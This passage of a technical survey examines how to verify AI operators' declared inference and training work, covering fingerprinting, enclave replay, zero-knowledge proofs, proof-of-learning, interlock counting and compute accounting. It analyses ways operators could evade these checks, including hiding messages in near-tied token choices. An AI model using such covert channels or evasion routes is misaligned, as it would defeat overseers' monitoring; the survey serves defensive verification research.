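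Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits). This seems to contradict the claim of 100% accuracy. The results probably depend on how large a change the operator makes and how the verifier sets the threshold. In Karvonen and colleagues' own tests, a classifier trained on TOPLOC's measurements detected 4-bit weights using relatively few tokens.

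A more basic weakness is that fingerprints don't show where the text came from. An operator could write an answer with a forbidden model, then run M over the finished text and record a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this still requires a full forward pass through M. But prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, so the deception might still be practical.

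Their own Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens as well. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server usually adds random noise to the scores, multiplied by a setting called temperature, and picks the highest total. If the operator and the verifier start their random number generators from the same seed, they get the same noise. The verifier runs the model on the finished text and calculates, for each position,

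gap = (verifier's highest total) − (total for the operator's token)

The gap is the difference in score between the token the verifier would have picked and the operator's token, so it is zero if they are the same. If the verifier's token scores 12.30 and the operator's scores 12.28, rounding could explain the difference, but a gap of 3 would suggest that the operator used another model or setting. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from machines known to run the declared model and settings.

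More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the team's honest runs. Token-DiFR reliably distinguished 4-bit weights from the declared 16-bit weights within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the operator was storing its intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and sends 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprinting methods. Like TOPLOC, it can't show how the operator chose the tokens.

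### What a tolerance lets through

The verifier has to set its threshold above the differences it finds among honest machines, so a wider range of permitted hardware and software leaves more room to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different GPUs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, it detected both within a few thousand tokens.

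One honest serving program differed from the others about as much as a system with 8-bit intermediate results did. A verifier that accepts that program will have trouble rejecting an operator that uses 8-bit results to free memory for something else.

An operator could also hide messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens. If it can choose freely between two tokens at 2% of positions, a million tokens could carry about 20,000 hidden bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. That is enough for a password or a short instruction, but far too little to smuggle out a large model quickly. The true capacity depends on the threshold and on how closely the verifier examines patterns in the choices.

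### Checking blocks of layers in an enclave

Most of these checks require someone to run the operator's model, but the operator may not want to share its weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this with AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune and run a private model. The company keeps the weights on its own premises, where an enclave repeats selected parts of the work.

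A large model doesn't fit into an ordinary CPU enclave, so AFTUNE divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. The company stores the activations and gradients that pass between blocks of layers and, at intervals, the weights and optimiser data. It hashes all of this on the GPU and sends the hashes to the customer, who chooses blocks to check. For each one, the enclave confirms that the stored data match the hashes, repeats the calculations and checks that the results match within a tolerance. The output of one block is the input of the next, so checking every block would cover the whole run.

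Larger blocks slow training less, but take longer to check. For full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 2,048 examples, Jin and colleagues report:

| Block | Extra training time | Data stored | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Storage could be a bigger problem than the delay. In the last row, training took only 128 seconds, so the company stored about 1.4 gigabytes a second. A full day at that rate would need about 120 terabytes, and frontier training is a much larger job. AFTUNE can save the weights less often and reconstruct them later, but the reconstruction has to match the original exactly, so the reconstructed layers need deterministic kernels.

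Jin and colleagues also calculated detection rates for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, using the same sampling argument as above. If the company skips half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks reveals this 99.3% of the time. If it tampers with 10% of the training data, checking 20% of all blocks reveals this only 35.9% of the time. A customer worried about data tampering can instead check only blocks that take in data, and checking 10% of those raises the detection rate to 97.8%. A change to 10% of the weights at a single step is the hardest to detect because it can fit entirely inside one block, so checking half the blocks gives only a 50% chance of finding it.

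These rates assume that the company can't predict which blocks the customer will check. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training has finished to run the checks, since the company might learn from earlier ones which blocks the customer tends to pick.

The team also tested whether an attacker could tamper with a computation while staying within the tolerance. They searched for the smallest changes to activations that would alter a model's answer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, these changes were often no larger than ordinary rounding differences, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the attacks were clearly visible. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit as the minimum for checking inference, even though 16-bit and 8-bit formats are much faster. They add that an attacker would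 struggle to find a suitable change while a user waits for an answer. But operators also run inference with no user waiting, for example to generate training data. Tampering with the weights was easier to detect because, even in bfloat16, successful attacks needed changes far larger than the rounding differences.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of inference shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a computation without repeating it or trusting an enclave. The operator first publishes a commitment, usually a kind of hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof of a statement such as "With the committed weights, this prompt and this random seed, the model produces this answer." Anyone can check the proof, and if the statement is false, the operator has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. The proof is called "zero-knowledge"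 because it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

Many of these systems check matrix products with a method called sum-check. Like Freivalds' test, it replaces a large comparison with one at a random point. Take the small matrices from before, and number their rows and columns 0 and 1. A simple formula can reproduce each matrix:

- X(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k
- W(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j
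- Y(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For example, Y(1, 1) = 19 + 24 + 3 + 4 = 50, the bottom-right number. These formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1, and matrix multiplication still holds there:

Y(i, j) = X(i, 0) × W(0, j) + X(i, 1) × W(1, j)

The check then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks random values for i and j, say 2 and 3. The formula for Y gives 100.
2. The operator must show that the sum on the right is also 100. It sends a formula in k for the terms of the sum, g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
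3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144.
4. The operator reveals X(2, 4) = 9 and W(4, 3) = 16, along with evidence that these values match its commitments. Since 9 × 16 = 144, the check passes.

If the operator had reported 51 instead of 50, the formula for Y would give 106 at the same point. The operator would then need a false g with g(0) + g(1) = 106. A false quadratic can agree with the true one for at most two values of k, and real systems choose k from a very large range, so step 3 would almost certainly expose the false one.

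For larger matrices, the method writes row and column numbers in binary and repeats steps 2 and 3 for each binary digit of k. The sum of 8,192 products in the linear layer needs only 13 rounds, because 8,192 = 2^13. In practice, the operator can derive the random numbers from hashes of its own earlier messages, so nobody has to send them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses sum-check for matrix products and handles functions such as exponentials by looking up values in public tables.

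### An exact model with slightly different answers

These proofs work with whole numbers, so the operator must replace the model's usual rounded arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for several Qwen models. The proofs also use arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2^31, so numbers start again from zero when they reach the prime. A false result that differed from the true one by exactly this prime would look correct, so Solberg proves that no intermediate result can grow large enough for this to happen.

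The integer version's outputs differ somewhat from the original model's. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the two versions ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. The loss may be acceptable, but the operator has to serve the integer version to its users, because a proof of the integer version's computation doesn't cover answers produced by the original model.

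### How long the proofs take

Solberg's proofs of inference take 41 to 50 times as long as serving the same tokens with the integer model. Arun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, but that figure is now out of date for inference.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a concurrent system from Anthropic that covers Llama 4 Maverick. This mixture-of-experts model uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. The table compares these systems with zkLLM, an earlier system from 2024.

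| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | Entire inference process | 388 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One forward pass | 803 s, plus 986 s for commitments | Karvonen and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations for 512 tokens | 131 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Solberg |
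| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 s each | Solberg |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The teams used different hardware, and the zkLLMPoT time leaves out parts of a complete proof. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the 1,024. According to Solberg, it also doesn't check random sampling, while Sable covers every token in an answer. Solberg is describing a rival system, but he also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and hiding the weights.

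Proving everything that the thousand declared accelerators did in a day would take more than 40,000 accelerator-days at Sable's ratio. Proving a sample is much more practical. For 4,096-token requests to a 32-billion-weight model, the 3,200 checks from the earlier example would take about 3.4 days on one GPU and, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request, cost about $205. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples within the model, proving only some of its layers. It reports tests on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-weight Llama 2, with only one run of the largest.

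Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals a little about the model's internal values, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. At 3,200 proofs a day, this would take less than a week. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and a private model would need a system such as FlashProve. The proofs are also large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

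Anchuri and colleagues offer a method that is much faster than a cryptographic proof but gives weaker guarantees. The operator commits to all the activations from one run, and the verifier asks to see a few of them along a path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The guarantees are weaker because they rely on assumptions about how well activations distinguish one model from another.

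### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove because every step adds a backward pass and an optimiser update. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and language models are far larger.

The paper's own method, zkLLMPoT, avoids this overhead by proving how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on new text. The auditor chooses the test text only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then proves the model's score. An auditor could use the same procedure to check a fairness measure or look for signs that the model has memorised a particular text.

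The work needed for the proof doesn't grow with the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the run. A developer could have used ten times the permitted computing power, or copied the weights from someone else, and the proof would still be valid. Evidence about the run has to come from another source, such as a transcript of saved weights and training data.

### Valid proofs and undeclared work

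A proof of inference shows that an answer follows from committed weights and a given prompt, but not which accelerator did the work or when. The operator can produce the proof days later in another building. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gong and colleagues that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation.

Even a perfect proof that the declared operations were carried out would not show what else the accelerators did that day. Suppose the operator could have answered all its users' prompts with 400 of the thousand accelerators. It could prove that it computed every answer as declared while the other 600 trained a different model.

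## Tying operations to their data and to earlier computation

Entry 3 in the serving example records that multiplying the block with hash a93f by the block with hash 7c1e gave the block with hash 20bd. A verifier can confirm this by recomputing the product. But the entry would still be correct if 7c1e were the hash of another model's weights, or if the prompts behind a93f came from a program that collects M's answers as training data. The verifier still needs to know which model the weights W belong to, what computation produced them, and where the prompts came from.

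The operation graph shows where most inputs came from, because they are outputs of earlier entries. Tracing them back eventually leads to a file in storage or data from the network. The graph ends there, so the verifier needs other evidence about that data.

### What a commitment fixes

An operator can commit to weights, a dataset or a set of prompts by handing over a hash now and the data later. With a single hash of a whole dataset, checking one document requires having all the others. The usual solution is a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For a million documents this takes 20 rounds. To show that a document belongs to the dataset, the operator supplies the document and the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, a total of 640 bytes of hashes.

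The same method works for weights. If the operator hashes each eighth of W separately, the verifier can match a GPU that holds only an eighth to the declared model. Commitments made during inference can also add little computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 1% for the operator on recent models such as Qwen3, but its guarantee covers only what a limited number of random checks would catch.

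A hash does not reveal what the data contains. If a rule forbids training on code for cyberattacks, someone has to inspect the dataset. A verifier that already has a forbidden file can hash it and search for a match among the documents' hashes, but changing one comma in the file prevents a match. The search can also harm an honest operator, because a competitor could use it to find out whether a particular book is in the dataset. Operators can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it.

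A hash also doesn't reveal where data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) goes further than most systems by tying the dataset's hash to a manifest that lists the data's sources, licences and preprocessing, along with limits on how much each source may contribute. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, the declared training program and the committed data. The proof would still be valid if the operator had listed a false source in the manifest.

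Starting weights raise the same problem. In the AFTUNE system described earlier, Jin and colleagues assume that the cloud company publishes a trusted hash of the base model and that the customer supplies the training data. Those assumptions are reasonable for a customer, but a verifier of an agreement also has to ask how much computing went into the base model. A hash of a prompt fixes its text but doesn't show who sent it. Users could sign their prompts, but an operator can also invent users and sign prompts in their names.

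### Proof-of-learning

The first detailed scheme for connecting weights to the computation behind them came from a dispute about ownership. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a developer whose model had been stolen to be able to prove that it had trained the model. The developer keeps a log of:

- the weights after every k training steps
- which examples went into each batch
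- hashes of those examples
- the training settings, such as the step size

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier first checks the starting weights, which must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with their own proof. A fine-tuned model therefore needs a chain of proofs back to a random start. The verifier then measures how much the weights changed between each saved copy and the next, and selects the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). For each of these, it loads the earlier copy, repeats the k steps with the logged examples and checks that the result is close enough to the later copy. Updates from honest training tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to appear among the large ones.

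The tests used two image-recognition networks, each trained on 50,000 small pictures for 200 epochs of 390 steps. Errors are given as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1%. Repeating a whole run of the smaller network, with the same starting weights and batches, gave an error of about 95%, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered this to 57% but did not help with the larger network. The verifier therefore has to check short segments and allow for small numerical differences.

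After only about seven training steps on the smaller network and one on the larger, the randomness test detected that the weights were no longer freshly initialised. The networks were still hardly better than guessing at that point.

Jia and colleagues point out that developers commonly save weights once per epoch anyway, and that the error over one epoch is well below the error over a full run. But if each epoch is a single segment, checking one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run. If the developer saves ten copies per epoch, the verifier can repeat only a tenth of the training, but the developer must store 2,000 copies instead of 200. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, 2,000 copies would take up 280 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's running averages. The verifier would also need almost all the training data, because with a tenth of each epoch checked,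 the chance that a given example is in none of the checked segments is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion.

Proof-of-learning was designed to catch a thief who has the finished weights but not the training history, and who gains nothing by forging a proof if that costs more than training. An operator under an agreement has the true history and might pay for a second training run to hide the first. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), also found that forged proofs could pass the original checks.

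### Shavit's hashed snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts proof-of-learning to international rules, using evidence from the chips as well as from the developer. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage and hashes them. It then either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing is random so that the operator can't predict a snapshot and swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

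The operator must later explain each hash with a training transcript consisting of the settings, the data in order and the intermediate weights. It initially hands over only hashes of the transcript. At the audit, it loads the transcript itself onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster reruns selected training segments, checks whether the run followed the rules and reports only the results.

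Shavit suggests two requirements that would make a transcript harder to invent. Every run would have to start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short seed, so an operator couldn't present one long run as several short ones, each supposedly initialised with the previous run's final weights. The chip would also log a hash of the data and settings before training began, when nobody could know which weights a later snapshot would capture. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this early commitment to reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training.

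The thousand accelerators serving M would be easier to check. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, they would produce about 100 snapshots on the declared day. Serving doesn't change the weights, so each snapshot should exactly match a piece of M and could be checked without repeating any training.

Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and a forbidden run continues to twice the limit. Only snapshots from the second half are incriminating, because the operator could legally have stopped before then. The second half takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. In a 30-day inspection period, each of these chips has a probability of 1 − e^−3, or 95%, of recording at least one snapshot. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with a probability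 of about 0.3%, and the sampling formula used earlier for false records gives

1 − (1 − 0.003)^771 ≈ 0.9

So 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding the run. Shavit estimates that the same limit would require 232,000 inspections a year if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows with the number of chips and their speed.

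The ongoing overhead comes from freezing the chips, storing the transcripts and repeating segments. Shavit doesn't measure it, but he expects it to grow in proportion to the computing power used and argues that developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%. He also leaves two large technical problems open: how the firmware can locate the weights in memory, and how it can distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, that the rules might exempt.

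The trusted cluster may be harder to arrange than any of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and call such a facility "a tall order".

### Proof-of-training-data

Shavit's scheme needs a reliable way to recognise a forged transcript. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to provide one, assuming the operator has the true transcript and plenty of time to forge another. Their method combines a restriction on how training starts with a test for memorised data.

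The restriction makes the random seed depend on the dataset. If d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a number the operator chooses, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₐ) ∥ r)

where ∥ joins strings, as before. Public random number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the operator later changes one example in the declared dataset, the seed changes and the data order becomes completely different. The saved weights from the real run would then fit the declared order no better than a random one. The operator also can't design examples that push the weights in a convenient direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when it has to choose the data.

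The memorisation test relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For an example d and saved weights V, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation = (average loss on text kept out of training) − (loss on d)

"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" found that a model's memorization of a training example d is highest, on average, in the first checkpoint saved after training on d, and then gradually fades. The verifier can therefore sample 1% of the examples from each training segment, calculate their loss at neighbouring checkpoints, and check whether memorization peaks at the point recorded in the transcript. If the operator fabricated the checkpoints, this pattern is missing.

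The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. The same pattern appeared in published copies of three Pythia models, the largest of which has a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The tests reliably showed when the operator had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's declared data. They could not detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier didn't have that data to test. But the weights moved unusually far when the team added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more in computer code from GitHub. Repeating the segment then confirmed that the transcript was false.

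These tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting repeated segments, which take as much computation as they did originally. Repeating all of the training would resolve most doubts, but Choi and colleagues note that a government would then need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't rule out a back door or the use of one copyrighted book. The verifier also needs access to the data, code and weights, as well as hardware that can repeat a segment. Like Shavit's early commitment, the seed requires the dataset to exist before training starts. A developer that collects data in large batches can compute a new seed for each batch, but the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. This is a much larger gap now than in 2023, because developers use far more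 reinforcement learning to train their leading models.

### Later replay methods

Newer systems still repeat selected segments, but they change what the operator stores and how the verifier chooses segments. *SciCheck* (2026), which is designed for scientific work, reduces the storage. For each segment, the scientist saves the starting state, the list of batches and the final weights. At the end of each epoch, the scientist publishes the root of a Merkle tree of these records, keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the rest. The disk therefore never holds more than one epoch of records plus the segments already drawn. However, nobody can check a deleted segment if suspicion arises later.

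*SciCheck* also holds that statistics alone can't show that a run took place, which is a reason to use tests like Choi and colleagues' only to choose which segments of a run to repeat. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies this choice for outsourced fine-tuning. It selects segments using measurements recorded during the run, and cites proof-of-learning, which chooses the largest updates, as a precedent.

A single false update is still hard to find by sampling. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this directly. It writes each training step as

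(next weights, next optimiser state) = f(weights, optimiser state, data)

and counts the steps where the equation fails. The protocol ties the weights to a running record by means of a compact geometric summary. The paper argues that a break in the record can't then be confined to a few steps, so a verifier could find it with a small number of random checks. If the argument holds against an operator with the resources of a state, it would remove one of the main weaknesses of replay.

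### Counting operations across machines

All of these methods reconstruct one training run from its records. Enforcing a limit on computing power also requires totaling operations across machines, because an operator might split a run among thousands of them. Petrie and Aarne propose counting the operations as the data moves. Their design routes all data entering or leaving an accelerator through a guarantee processor called an interlock. Each interlock needs an accurate count of its accelerator's operations, which a verified operation graph could supply.

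The count works as follows:

1. Each accelerator is off long enough to lose whatever was in its memory, then starts again.
2. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front of it. The log lists every source that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

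Suppose that accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With one running total per machine, A's first 2,000 operations count twice:

| Event | Single total | Log by source |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B | B has 2,000 | B's log: A 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
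| B sends its result to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

A machine with a single total could keep the larger number instead of adding the two, which would give the correct 3,000 here. But if A did 500 more operations while it waited, only the separate counts would give the true total of 3,500. The larger of 2,500 and 3,000 would be too low, and their sum of 5,500 would be too high.

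During a long transfer, the accelerator can keep calculating after the log is sent, and the new results can affect the data still to be sent. Petrie and Aarne therefore add a margin to the sender's count. If A has done 2,000 operations and is expected to do up to 50 more during the transfer, the log gives 2,050, and the interlock stops the transfer if A exceeds that count. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends. The margins don't build up over many transfers, because receivers keep only the highest count from each source instead of adding the counts together.

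The total covers all the work that could have influenced a result, which may be much more than the work that actually influenced it. If an accelerator has served M for a month and then sends one short message to a training cluster, the cluster's log gains a month of serving. Operators would have to restart machines between jobs to avoid this. The log can also miss work whose results never leave a machine, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

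### The cost of sending the log

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of about 30 megabytes for a log with a million sources is sound. An entry for an accelerator has a 16-byte ID, a 12-byte count and one bit to mark the type of source, so a million entries take up 28.1 megabytes. If every source were instead a piece of outside data with a 32-byte hash, the log would take up about 32 megabytes. A 12-byte count is also sensible, since an H100 at full speed would overflow an 8-byte count in about five hours.

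They consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. This is true of large gradient transfers, where the log would add about 3% to each gigabyte, but not of tensor parallelism, which exchanges partial results at every layer. For the earlier linear layer with its batch of 4,096 tokens, the block Y is 67 megabytes, so the log would add about 45%. When the accelerators generate one token for one user, the block is a single row of 16 kilobytes, so the log would be about 1,800 times as large as the data.

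Sending the log takes 33 microseconds at 900 gigabytes a second, the speed Petrie and Aarne use for NVLink. With 80 layers and two exchanges per layer, this adds more than 5 milliseconds to the time for each token, compared with the 21 milliseconds that the two H100s in the decode example need to read the weights.

Most serving groups would have much shorter logs, because they don't exchange data with a million other machines. A log of the thousand declared accelerators is 28 kilobytes, still more than the 16 kilobytes of data. Prompts could be a bigger problem, because a million of them would add 32 megabytes to the log if each counts as a separate piece of outside data.

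The simplest remedy would be for interlocks to send only the entries that have changed since the last transfer. Inside an eight-GPU server, only eight counts, totaling 224 bytes, would normally change between two exchanges. Petrie and Aarne suggest having intermediate machines combine the counts of a group, or leaving some accelerators out of the local log, depending on how the network is arranged. Combined counts save space but can bring back double counting if one member's work also arrives by another route.

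### Earlier work hidden in outside data

The log is complete only for data that comes from other interlocks. A file from outside arrives without a count of the computation used to produce it. It could contain weights from an undeclared training run or examples written by a large model. Data leaving the system can carry a signed certificate with its log, but an operator could stop a run just below the limit, export the weights, discard the certificate and reload the weights as new data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record a hash of all unknown data, and suggest two ways to use the hash.

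One approach is to audit where the data came from. An auditor inspects the dataset, perhaps by tracing a random sample of documents to their sources, and signs its hash if the data appears to be the work of humans. If the interlock's hash matches the signed one, the accelerators received exactly the data the auditor saw. The audit would catch a file of weights presented as text. Model-generated text is harder to identify by reading and is now common on web pages, so the auditor would need reliable records of where documents came from.

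Experience with photographs and videos suggests that such records are hard to maintain. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed information about origin to media files. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that certification of C2PA products relies largely on what their makers report, and that certifiers don't examine how the products work or review their source code. Signatures can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An audit of training data would need signatures that stay valid for as long as the agreement lasts, and auditors who examine the data themselves.

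The other remedy is an enforced delay. The interlock accepts outside data only if an auditor confirms that it saw the data's hash at least a set time ago, or if the hash appears in an old enough entry of a public blockchain. This slows down an operator that wants to continue a finished run under a new name, though it doesn't reveal what the data is.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that stops each workload at 10^26 operations and imposes a three-month delay. They calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine delays between them, which add up to 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. At full speed, 100,000 H100s need about 11.6 days for 10^26 operations, so ten runs would take almost four months and the whole project about 31 months. With more accelerators, the total would approach 27 months.

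The delay slows each chain of runs but doesn't limit the operator's total computation. While one set of weights waits, the same accelerators can work on another. A patient operator could have several oversized models at the end of the 27 months.

A delay of months is also impossible for prompts, since users expect an answer within seconds. The rule would have to apply only to data that can affect a model's weights, and the verifier would need the operation graph to confirm that prompts don't affect them. Developers who train on users' feedback or recent news would have to use data that is three months old.

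An operator could also divide a large run among several groups of accelerators that each stay below the limit and exchange data. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might slow this down, because ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step. The interlock could impose the delay itself if it had room to hold the incoming data. At 100 gigabytes a second, the full speed of a current network card, three seconds of data take up 300 gigabytes. But Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. A delay of a few seconds would also barely slow training methods that exchange data only occasionally.

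## Accounting for all machine time, memory and traffic

The checks so far test whether the operator's records are true. An operator can pass all of them by recording its declared work honestly and leaving out other work. A declaration is complete if it includes all the work the accelerators did.

Checking more records won't reveal a hidden training run, because omitted work has no record. To find it, the verifier needs evidence about the machines themselves: how long they ran, what was in their memory and what data they sent.

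### Adding up the operations

Compute accounting compares the work that the accelerators could have done with the work that the operator declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to report each customer's computing:

operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the accelerators reach. At full utilisation, the thousand H100s could do about 8.6 × 10^22 operations in a day. If the declared serving used 30% of that, it would account for 2.6 × 10^22 operations and leave about 6 × 10^22 unexplained.

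An operator that could put all the unexplained capacity into one training run would reach 10^24 operations in 17 days. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposal to ban pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, above that threshold.

But unexplained capacity is not evidence of hidden work, because accelerators often wait for memory when serving a model. In the earlier decode example with one user, an honest operator would leave more than 99% of the capacity unexplained. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation figures from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The verifier therefore has to estimate how efficiently the operator could have done the declared work.

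One of their methods counts the hours that each chip was active, for example with an electricity meter on each server. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose serving M can achieve at most 40% utilisation. The declared work then accounts for 18,000 of the 24,000 chip-hours that the thousand accelerators ran. The remaining 6,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 250 accelerators running all day. At 40% utilisation, those 250 would need about 116 days to perform 10^24 operations.

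The result depends heavily on the estimate of 40%. If the verifier assumes 30% instead, the declared work accounts for every chip-hour, and an operator that has secretly learned to reach 40% can hide 6,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifier assumes 40% and an honest operator only manages 30%, the verifier raises a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, although this would mean giving technology to a rival. Some operators also run below peak efficiency for good reason, such as to give users faster answers.

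Many training programs save memory by computing activations twice. By the earlier rule of thumb, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6 operations per weight per token to 8. An operator that falsely claimed to do this could hide a quarter of its operations. The verifier could limit how much repetition it accepts, but a strict limit would make honest training less efficient. Inference normally has no such repetition.

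An operator with several kinds of server could also lie about which server did which job. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 operations of each workload and claims that each ran on the server that is worse at it, which accounts for all the machine time. It actually ran each workload on the better server and did 200 operations of each. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only reasonably efficient assignments of workloads to servers.

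Scher and Thiergart describe the verifier's aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, which doesn't require explaining every chip-hour. This is much harder for large clusters. If a quarter of a cluster's accelerators were unverified, they would need months to reach 10^24 operations in a cluster of 1,000, but little more than a day in a cluster of 100,000.

### Timing and memory challenges

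Another approach is to give an accelerator a task that it can finish on time only if it isn't busy with something else. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested several such tasks. In one, the verifier sends a puzzle that requires large matrix multiplications, checks the answer with Freivalds' test and measures how long the GPU took. The average times on an H100 were:

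| Other work on the GPU | Time to solve the puzzle |
|---|---|
| None | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 3.00 s |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 3.80 s |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 4.69 s |

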